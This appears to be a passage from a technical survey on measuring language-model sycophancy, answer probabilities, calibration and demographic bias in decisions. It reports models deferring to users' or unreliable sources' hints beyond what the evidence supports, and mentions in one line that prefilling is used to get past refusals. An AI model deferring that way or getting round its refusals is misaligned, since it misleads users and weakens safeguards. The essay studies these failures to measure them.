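Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers and makes mistakes independently of the model. By Bayes' rule, the user's opinion should multiply the model's odds for the answer the user favours by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. This adds 0.85 to the log-odds, whatever the model's prior probability.

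A model that gave A a probability of 0.6 should switch when this user says B, because B's probability rises to 0.61. A model that gave A 0.9 should keep its answer but lower A's probability to 0.79. If it instead lowered A's probability to 0.55, it would have moved more than twice as far in log-odds as the evidence justified, without flipping its answer. Counting every flip as a fault therefore penalizes the justified switch and misses the excessive shift. Measuring probability shifts also penalizes justified updates if the target shift is zero, as in *THESIS-MoE*.

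Shapira and colleagues argue that an evaluator should judge an update by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer proved correct. They also tested whether models that resist users still respond to better evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer in 21% of cases when it came from the user and in 27% when it came from a source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore had low rates of both deferring to users and updating on good evidence. System prompts written to reduce deference to users also made the models follow reliable sources less often.

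A user who offers no evidence can still give a model a reason to check its work. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when the user did not object, and in 70% to 91% after four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. In contrast, when the user stated the opposite answer to Claude Haiku 4.5, 98% of its replies without visible calculations changed sides, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. The same flip rate could therefore result from checking in one model and deference in the other.

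### Comparing the user with someone else

*BASIL* separates the weight a model gives to an opinion from the extra weight it gives because the opinion is the user's. The model reads about a situation, such as an unfinished negotiation, and a piece of evidence E about an outcome X. It then states the probability of X given E under three conditions: the prompt contains no opinion, says that a named person believes X will happen, or has the user say "I believe" it will. *BASIL* measures sycophancy as the change in the log-odds of X from the named-person condition to the user condition.

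Six models judged negotiations and other conversations, the morality of actions, and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable. The table shows how much the user's belief shifted the models' estimates in total, and how much larger that shift was than the one from the named person's belief. It uses one written estimate per question.

| Model | Total, raw | Total, calibrated | User-specific, raw | User-specific, calibrated |
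|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 1.150 | 1.163 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.624 | 0.613 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.351 | 0.340 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.315 | 0.201 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.402 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

The control changes the ranking of the models. GPT-4o mini moved further than Phi-4 in total, but most of its movement (0.323) also occurred when the belief belonged to someone else. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent estimates reduced the user-specific push from 1.163 to 0.120, but raised the named person's push from about zero to 0.657. A test of the user's influence alone would have missed that increase.

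*BASIL* also asks whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another. The model gives its prior probability of X, and the probability of seeing the evidence if X is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it should state after seeing E:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

If the prior is 0.5 and the evidence has a probability of 0.6 when X is true and 0.3 when it is false, the consistent answer is 0.67. A model whose estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.85 when the user's opinion is added moves from 3 points above that answer to 18 points above it. But if the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.65, it becomes more consistent. Across the six models, the user's belief generally increased the error where the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it where the model had underreacted. This pattern is almost inevitable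 given how the cases were sorted, because an upward move takes an estimate further from a lower target and usually closer to a higher one.

The raw and calibrated columns agree for a similar reason. To calibrate, the researchers adjusted each prior to match how often such outcomes occurred, then multiplied the odds of the later estimates by the same factor. That factor cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from another, apart from the effects of limiting estimates to between 0 and 1, so the agreement doesn't separately confirm the result. The log-odds gap between a model's estimate and the Bayesian one also stays the same. The study found that calibration reduced the average error, but this must be mostly because it moved both numbers to parts of the probability scale where the same gap covers fewer percentage points. For GPT-4o mini, the user's belief lowered the error by 0.012 with raw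 probabilities and raised it by 0.004 with calibrated ones.

The formula updates on E but treats the user's opinion as carrying no information, so it leaves open how much that opinion is worth. Comparing the user with the named person only partly settles this, because a model may also give the named person too much weight, and a user who took part in a negotiation may know more about it than an outsider.

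### A source with a stated accuracy

Guo and colleagues supplied the missing number by telling the model how often a source was right. They began with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and in other runs replaced the professor with the user's friend or dog. Three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, answered 800 four-option exam questions with and without the hints, writing out their reasoning every time. For each question and condition, the researchers sampled 500 answers from each of Qwen and Gemma and 200 from SmolLM3. They chose the hinted options, right or wrong, so that the models' starting probabilities for them ranged from near 0 to near 1.

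If k of n answers match the hint, the log-odds of the hinted option against all the others combined are about log(k / (n − k)). Guo and colleagues added one half to both counts to keep the result finite when k is 0 or n. The average push was roughly constant for starting probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. For the dog, it was 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. For the professor, it was 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma.

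A push of 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, enough to raise a hinted option from 0.10 to 0.55. The other options largely kept their relative proportions. The size of the push varied a lot between questions, but when the friend's hint had a large effect on a question, the dog's usually did too. Guo and colleagues could therefore predict a model's response to one source much better if they knew its responses to the other two.

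A constant push in log-odds is the form that Bayes' rule requires for a source of fixed reliability, so the form alone doesn't show a fault. The size can. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is correct, the source names it with probability r. If X is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The correct push is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

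log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25%, the source is guessing, so the push should be zero. Below 25%, a hint is evidence against the option it names. Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that the source had one of nine accuracies, with 200 questions per model.

| Stated accuracy | Correct push | Qwen's push | Gemma's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.003 | 1.723 |
| 1% | −3.497 | 2.826 | 1.679 |
| 5% | −1.846 | 2.526 | 1.515 |
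| 25% | 0 | 2.696 | 1.592 |
| 50% | 1.099 | 2.888 | 1.613 |
| 75% | 2.197 | 3.300 | 1.680 |
| 95% | 4.043 | 3.989 | 1.913 |
| 99% | 5.694 | 4.306 | 1.945 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.405 | 2.099 |

Raising the source's accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the push, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the hinted option when the source was guessing, and even when the prompt said the source was never right. An evaluator who had tested only the 95% source would have found Qwen's push almost exactly correct.

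This test had no bare-mention control, so some of the push at 25% may come from the option merely appearing in the prompt. That cannot explain the weak response to accuracy, since every prompt named the option in the same way. At the top of the table, the number of samples is a larger worry, because with 200 answers the measured log-odds cannot exceed 6.0, and a push from an already high starting probability looks smaller than it is. Guo and colleagues' calculation also assumes that the model accepts the stated accuracy and that its answer frequencies without a hint represent its prior beliefs. Doubt about the stated accuracy might justify a weaker response, but it would hardly justify treating a source as good evidence when it is described as worse than guessing.

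The models could move away from an option when the prompt ruled it out directly. "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" pushed Qwen by −3.1 and Gemma by −1.5 on average. But a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still moved both towards the named option, by about 0.44 on average. When the hint was in a web page excerpt, a warning not to trust the excerpt reduced the push by 1 to 2, but it remained clearly positive.

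Guo and colleagues suggest that training which rewards agreement with hints could cause this. They trained a very small model on an artificial task, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a useless one, and it became more likely to follow both. Such training can therefore produce the pattern, but they couldn't check whether it did so in Qwen or Gemma because they had no access to those models' training.

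### The price of the controls

The basic controls add little work when a model answers immediately. An evaluator needs four prompts per question instead of two: the plain prompt, one with the cue, one with a neutral sentence of similar length, and one that only mentions the same option as the cue. All four are needed for both greedy answers and probabilities read at the answer slot. Repeating a few prompts unchanged will show whether the system itself is stable.

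Measuring flips by sampling also requires repeats without the cue, and subtracting one noisy rate from another adds their variances. If both rates are near 50%, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points (with 95% confidence) takes about 770 independent pairs of answers with the cue and as many without. Huang and Zhang's full set of controls, which also varied the wording of the objection and the answer format, took about 760,000 replays across eleven models. Confidence bounds on each rate, as described earlier, show whether a smaller test can support the comparison.

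Testing whether an update is reasonable takes more computation, because the evaluator has to vary the strength of the evidence. Guo and colleagues' main experiment required 1.6 million reasoned answers each from Qwen and Gemma (800 questions in four conditions, with 500 samples of each combination). Testing nine stated accuracies added 360,000 answers per model. The researchers left out larger models because of the expense.

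Taking fewer samples saves money but narrows the range of influence an evaluator can measure. With 20 answers per question, the measured log-odds cannot exceed 3.7, so even a correct response to a 95% source could not be measured in full on a question that started evenly balanced. Stated accuracies of 5% and 75% would work better with 20 answers, because the correct pushes, −1.85 and 2.20, stay within range on questions that start near even and still differ by about 4.

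## Do answer probabilities show what a model will say or believes?

Reading probabilities at the answer slot avoids these sampling limits, because a single run of the model gives log-odds of any size. But the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would write. Even if it is, its probability may be a poor measure of the model's confidence that the answer is true. Evaluators can check fairly easily whether the letter matches the written answer, but showing that a probability expresses a belief is much harder.

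### Letters and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option letter that six instruction-tuned models rated most probable as the first token with the option chosen in their written replies. They generated the replies with greedy decoding and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the letter and the reply disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals were a major cause. The smallest model declined to answer about half of the questions, regardless of which letter was most probable, but many disagreements did not involve refusals.

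Comparing overall scores would not have shown how often the written answers and letters disagreed. On MMLU, the smallest Llama model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its letters, a gap of about six points, but the two disagreed on 51.4% of the questions. For Mixtral 8x7B, the scores were 0.4 points apart and the two disagreed on 9.0% of the questions. Because a flip is a change on a single item, the evaluator has to check item by item whether the letters match the written answers.

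The mismatch can also make a cue seem to affect written answers more than it does. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama model's leading letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly.

The answer letter read from a model's probabilities can also be less stable than its written answer. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shuffled the answer options and measured how much each model's choice varied, using entropy, which is zero when the choice never changes. For the small Llama 2 model, entropy was 1.04 for letters and 0.68 for written answers. For Mistral 7B, whose letters and written answers disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, it was 0.52 for both. Part of the problem was that the letter was read at the start of the reply. Gemma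 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter came later. Reading the later position made its letters slightly more stable, but its written answers were still more stable.

### Supplying the opening words

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. In misalignment, the reply starts with something other than an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the reply starts with a word that looks like an option letter but isn't the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

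Evaluators can easily overlook a mismatch between the letter probabilities and the model's full replies because they usually compare only the letters with one another. Suppose the probability that a reply begins with "Sure" is 0.97, with A 0.012 and with B 0.008. Among the letters, A leads B by 60% to 40%, but this describes only the 2% of replies that begin with A or B. The replies that begin with "Sure" may mostly choose B. Adding up the letters' original probabilities would show how few replies the comparison covers.

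Cappelletti and colleagues tested a repair called prefilling. The evaluator writes the opening words of the model's reply, here "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and reads the probabilities of the next token. Over 14 benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of eight models by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Asking the model in the prompt to answer only with an option was less reliable. With prefilling, the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was also more often an option letter, as these results on MMLU show.

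| Model | Without prefilling | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Even with prefilling, Phi-4's leading token was not a letter on more than half of the questions, so evaluators still need to check for this. Prefilling also changes the behaviour under test. Attackers use it to get past a model's refusals, and a model whose reply already begins "my answer is" has little opportunity to refuse, ask what the user meant, or reason first. Prefilling made the letter answers more accurate, but that doesn't show that the model would have given them if it had written its own opening.

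In their sycophancy tests, Yao and colleagues checked whether the letter a model wrote matched the one it had rated most probable. They asked for a single letter and ended each prompt with "Answer:", which they prefilled in the chat format. After reading the letters' probabilities, they let the model continue writing. The written letter matched the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time for every model, format and dataset, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. In the single-turn tests, at most 0.2% of replies named a letter and then argued against it. This is strong evidence that the flips they found were real for short answers, but a longer reply might have reached a different conclusion.

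### After a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities at the answer slot show how likely each answer is given that reasoning, but not how likely the reasoning itself was. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the next letter is almost certain to be B, even if the model could easily have reasoned its way to A. *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing among reasoning chains, scores the probability of a chain separately from the probability of the answer given that chain.

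Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought lead to A and 40% to B, and at the end of each chain the model gives that chain's answer a probability of 0.99. A cue changes the split to 30% and 70%. Averaged over all chains, the probability of A falls from about 0.60 to 0.30, a fall of about 1.2 in log-odds. But if an evaluator samples one chain with the cue and one without, there is a 46% chance that both give the same answer and the evaluator records no shift. Otherwise, the measured shift is 9.2 in log-odds, usually towards B but sometimes towards A. Neither result is close to 1.2, because the cue changed which chains the model wrote but not how certain it was at the end of them.

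In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), Fu, Conde and colleagues measured how reasoning affects the last token in seven models. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven, and by more when that option was wrong. The probabilities still gave some indication of whether the reasoning was sound. In one example, a coherent but mistaken argument ended in an option with a probability of 94%, whereas sound arguments typically gave more than 99%.

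The remedy is to sample whole answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this from successive points in a chain of reasoning. It keeps the text up to each point, samples many continuations under the same settings, and counts the answers they reach, with a separate category for unreadable ones. Sampling from the start shows how often users would see each answer, while later points show when the reasoning settled the answer.

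### Calibration

Whether the probabilities express belief is a harder question, and researchers usually begin with calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts N answers into bins by probability and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average probability in bin m|

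where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Calibration alone says little about whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Brier score, used earlier in the dispute over emergent abilities, is sensitive to both. In its simplest form it is the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability of the chosen answer and o is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table compares three models that each get 70 of 100 questions right.

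| Probability given to the chosen answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all 100 questions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on all 100 questions | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on 50 questions (45 right), 0.5 on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

The last two models are both perfectly calibrated, but only the last one distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. The Brier score is a proper score, so a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true probability rather than exaggerating it.

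### Why base models are calibrated and assistants often aren't

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when the prompt labelled the options with letters. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated on part of MMLU, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

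*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for when a model's answer probabilities match its accuracy. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce its average loss (on two-option questions, from 0.696 to 0.673). If such a correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. But the model can make the correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach. Training that rewards preferred answers gives no comparable penalty for overconfidence.

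They tested this by sampling 50 replies to each open-ended question and using the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. In over 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one lineage, supervised fine-tuning left calibration mostly intact, but preference optimisation damaged it. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Fu and colleagues found that confidence measured from the last token after reasoning tends to be too high, so the two measures can disagree sharply about the same answer.

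Recent measurements mostly confirm that post-training damages calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a harder form of MMLU. Calibration error was 5 to 32 times as large after tuning, while accuracy changed by at most three points. For Gemma-3-12B, calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. On another difficult benchmark, Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

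*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that tuning raised calibration error on MMLU more than the chat format did. The average error was 0.06 for six base models, 0.19 for their tuned versions given the same plain prompts, and 0.22 for the tuned versions in chat format.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions under three measures of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3 and found the opposite, so model family can't explain the conflict, though differences in prompts and questions might. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that six reasoning models expressed better-calibrated confidence than their non-reasoning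 counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. An assistant's stated confidence may therefore be more trustworthy than the probability of its last token.

### Repairs

The simplest way to correct the probabilities is to change the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of an early assistant model on three tests. With two options, this temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. They warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature couldn't correct.

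Hu and colleagues instead averaged the weights of each base model with those of its tuned version. One mixture of the Llama-3.1-8B models answered 33.0% of questions correctly on a graduate-level science test, compared with 29.1% for the tuned model, and its calibration error was 0.065 instead of 0.320. Because the base model has no safety training, Hu and colleagues also measured toxicity, which increased with the base model's share. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reduced the loss of calibration during tuning with label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without needing the right answers.

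Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced models' overconfidence by presenting a model's answer as the user's, which requires no access to the weights. They showed a model an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The question and proposed answer were the same in both cases, so the difference also makes it harder to treat either confidence level as the model's belief.

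### Three uses of a probability

An evaluator who wants to predict how often a model will give an answer doesn't need its probabilities to be calibrated to the truth. If the model answers immediately and samples at temperature 1, a letter with a probability of 0.95 will appear in 95% of replies, even if it is right only 70% of the time. Recalibration can make this prediction worse. If raising the temperature lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.86, the lower figure may be a better estimate of whether the answer is correct, but a model deployed at temperature 1 will still give that answer 99% of the time.

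Comparing a model's log-odds with and without a cue requires a stable scale. If overconfidence multiplies all of the log-odds by the same factor, a cue still shifts them in the same direction, and the ranking of different cues stays the same. Comparing the size of the shift between models then requires the scale correction described in the section on sycophancy. Comparing prompts with and without a cue is less reliable if the cue changes how the answer letters relate to the written reply, as the sample answer "C" did in the large Llama model. An evaluator should therefore check the letters against written answers both with and without the cue.

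Calling a shift a change of belief requires more evidence than either of these. Yao and colleagues describe the change in log-odds as showing how far a suggestion shifted the model's belief, but in their own tests, merely mentioning an option also shifted the log-odds, even though the mention gave no reason to think the option was true. Good calibration also wouldn't show that a belief had changed, because it is an average over many questions, and a model that is calibrated on plain prompts may not be calibrated when a user has stated an opinion.

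The result should also hold when the evaluator asks the question in a different way. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell substantially. A model's probabilities can evidently compare the listed options well but be a poor guide to whether any of them is right. The largest model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, though it was overconfident at the extremes. A shift in probability would be better evidence of changed belief if it exceeded the effect of merely mentioning an answer, also appeared in true-or-false questions and free replies, and was consistent with the model's other probability estimates. *BASIL* tests this last kind of consistency.

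### Could better calibration cause more flips?

Overconfidence gives a model large margins, which prevent flips. Reducing overconfidence might therefore make a model easier to sway, depending on how this affects the push. For a correct answer to a two-option question, the table compares two ways of reducing the margin from 5 to 2. The percentages show how often the model answers wrongly when it samples at temperature 1.

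| Model | Margin | Push | Flip | Wrong without the cue | Wrong with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 3.0 | no | 0.7% | 12% |
| All log-odds divided by 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | no | 12% | 31% |
| Only the margin reduced | 2.0 | 3.0 | yes | 12% | 73% |

Dividing all the log-odds by the same number works like raising the temperature, so it doesn't change the flip rate under greedy decoding. Further training or mixing weights could reduce the margin but not the push to match, which would then flip the answer.

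Hu and colleagues did not test how their mixtures respond to a user's opinion, so this remains an inference. The effect would probably depend on the setting. Yao and colleagues' results for base models suggest that a mixture closer to the base model might flip more when the original prompt includes the opinion, and less when a user objects afterwards without naming an alternative. Researchers could test this by measuring the margin, push and flips of several mixtures on the same questions.

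More flips would not necessarily make the model worse. If the repair lowered confidence mainly on wrong answers, many of the added flips could be corrections, so a developer would need to count flips from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately before rejecting the repair.

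## Bias: does a gap in scores predict who is selected?

When a bank or employer screens applicants with a language model, the effect of a gap in scores depends on the rule that turns the model's output into decisions. Suppose the model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.70 for one group and 0.65 for an equally qualified group. If the bank samples one answer per applicant at temperature 1, the second group will get, on average, five fewer approvals per hundred applicants. If the bank approves everyone whose "yes" is more probable than "no", the gap in approvals depends on how many applicants are close to 0.5. If it approves the ten applicants with the highest probabilities, only the applicants' ranking matters.

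When the output is a quantity, such as a salary, there may be no threshold. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. An employer who offered the estimated salaries would reproduce the whole gap. The models also recommended jobs, and these leaned only slightly more towards management for the male versions. Names, honorifics and pronouns explain only part of the salary gap, because the versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

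### The probability of "yes" in 70 decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as job offers, loans, parole and organ transplants, all worded so that "yes" favoured the person concerned. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. They then measured the probability that Claude 2.0 gave to "yes" as its answer. "Yes" and "no" together had more than 0.99 of the probability on average, leaving very little for any other reply.

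The discrimination score for an attribute is the estimated shift it causes in the log-odds of "yes" against "no", relative to a 60-year-old white man. The score uses log-odds because a probability near 0 can fall only slightly, and one near 1 can rise only slightly. If the probability of "yes" is 0.50 for the 60-year-old white man, a score of 1 means it rises to 0.73.

When the prompt stated the attributes, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Race had smaller effects when the prompt gave only a name. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or to ignore the person's demographics, cut the average score to about 0.15, while the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

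The discrimination score measures influence, but not how many people would get a different decision. If the model approves whenever "yes" is more probable than "no", a score of 1 changes the outcome only when the reference applicant's probability of "yes" is between 0.27 and 0.50.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, adapted the questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. The models answered many of them with near certainty. Huijzer and Chen reported gaps in percentage points, first for all 70 questions and then for those on which "yes" had an average probability between 5% and 95%. The table shows the gap between the most and least favoured of six ethnic or national backgrounds when the prompt stated the background.

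| Model and language | Gap, all 70 questions | Gap, less certain questions | Number of less certain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 4.38 | 9.63 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 5.56 | 16.29 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, English | 2.61 | 10.22 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 3.70 | 19.48 | 10 |

For GPT-4o in Dutch, both gaps favour African-American over European-American applicants. The ten less certain questions account for about three quarters of the total, and the gap on the other 60 averages only about one point. An evaluator who saw only the overall gap of 3.70 would think that background hardly mattered, although it mattered a lot when the model was undecided. But the gap of 19.48 comes from only ten questions, so it is a rough guide to other undecided cases.

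### When the average gap misses the selection gap

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether gaps in scores predict who gets selected. They used ten open models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters. In the screening task, each model read a job description and a résumé and answered whether the candidate was a good fit. The candidate's score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The task covered four jobs, with six résumés of varying quality for each, and the names on the résumés signalled gender and race.

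The researchers then simulated 1,800 rounds of selection. Each round had eight candidates, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and the *k* highest-scoring candidates won. In a second task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5, and essays by native speakers competed with essays by students from ten Asian countries and regions. An essay's score was the average of the five grades, weighted by their probabilities.

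For each group, the selection gap is the share of its candidates who won minus the share in a reference group (white men in the screening task, native speakers in the essay task). Cyberey and colleagues asked how well several measures computed from the scores predicted this gap. The simplest was the difference between the groups' average scores. Two others, the earth mover's distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compare the full distributions of scores. The last, the rank-biserial correlation, uses only the order of the candidates. It pairs every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other and takes

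share of pairs the first group wins − share of pairs it loses

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the selection gap among all candidates and among qualified candidates only.

| Measure | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
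| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In résumé screening, the difference in average scores barely predicted the selection gap. The correlation between the two stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of candidates selected, *k*, rose from 1 to 5.

For example, a strong and a weak candidate from each of groups A and B apply for one interview, and two models score all four.

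| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate, A | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Strong candidate, B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weak candidate, A | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Weak candidate, B | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Difference in average score | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Who gets the interview | always A | A or B, by lot |

Model 1 scores group A only 0.01 higher on average, but the strong candidates are so close that this difference gives group A every interview. Model 2's average gap is 20 times as large, but it comes entirely from two candidates who had no chance of an interview. The average can even favour the group that is never selected. If Model 1 gave the weak candidate from group A a score of 0.10, the average would favour group B by about 0.10, and group A would still get every interview.

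The mismatch arises because the difference in average scores is the average of the selection gaps at all possible cut-offs. For scores between 0 and 1, a group's average score equals the share of the group that would pass a cut-off, averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1. In Model 2, group A has a 50-percentage-point advantage at any cut-off between 0.20 and 0.60 and none elsewhere, so the difference in average scores is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. An employer who interviews only one person never uses a cut-off in that range.

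The average gap in scores would predict selection well if the selection gap were similar at all cut-offs. Cyberey and colleagues found that the average worked well in the essay task, where scores were fairly symmetrical. The résumé scores were bunched towards the top with a long tail of low ones, so a few very low scores could dominate the average, while tiny differences near the top decided who was selected. Log-odds might have helped by spreading out the top scores, since 0.990 and 0.995 differ by 0.7 in log-odds. The researchers didn't test this, and log-odds would still count differences far below the cut-off, which don't affect selection.

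The rank-biserial correlation has a built-in advantage because the candidates' order also determined who was selected. But in the example it is 0.25 for Model 2, even though that model gives neither group an advantage. This happens because the correlation counts the order of weak candidates as much as the order of strong ones. If an evaluator knows how an employer will select people, simulating the selection is better than any summary of the scores. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness in résumé screening, the usual measures often rated models with larger selection gaps as fairer.

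An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found small average gaps in scores that would visibly affect hiring. GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher on average, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of the total, Black women's chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, white women's 1.4 higher and Black men's 1.4 lower. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.38 means that a small share of applicants moved by five points or more, some of them across the cut-off, rather than that every applicant's score moved slightly.

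### Clear emergencies and ambiguous calls

In hiring, bias can decide only the close contests. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, found a similar pattern in emergency calls. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read transcripts and assigned one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions. In some scenarios, only one version mentioned Islamic dress or described the suspect as a Black man. In the rest, the versions differed in whether a person was male or female. Each model classified each version 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

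Six scenarios described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. The other nine were more ambiguous, such as a man loitering near a monument or someone following the caller home. The average absolute shift was 0.015 levels in the violent scenarios and 0.207 in the ambiguous ones. There were 330 shifts, one for each combination of model, scenario and language. All 34 shifts of at least half a level came from ambiguous scenarios.

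The direction of the effect varied. A reference to Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the average priority of an abandoned bag at a subway station by 0.39 levels in English, but lowered that of the man at the monument by 0.23. Averaging the signed effects would have cancelled some of them out. Guey and colleagues describe the two groups of scenarios first by their results and then by their content. If they divided the scenarios after seeing the results, their significance test overstates the certainty of the difference between the groups, though violence in progress is a natural category.

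The near-zero shifts in clear emergencies show that the cue didn't change the dispatch. As in the sycophancy tests, large margins may still have hidden an influence that would matter on vaguer calls, because the audit recorded only the chosen level.

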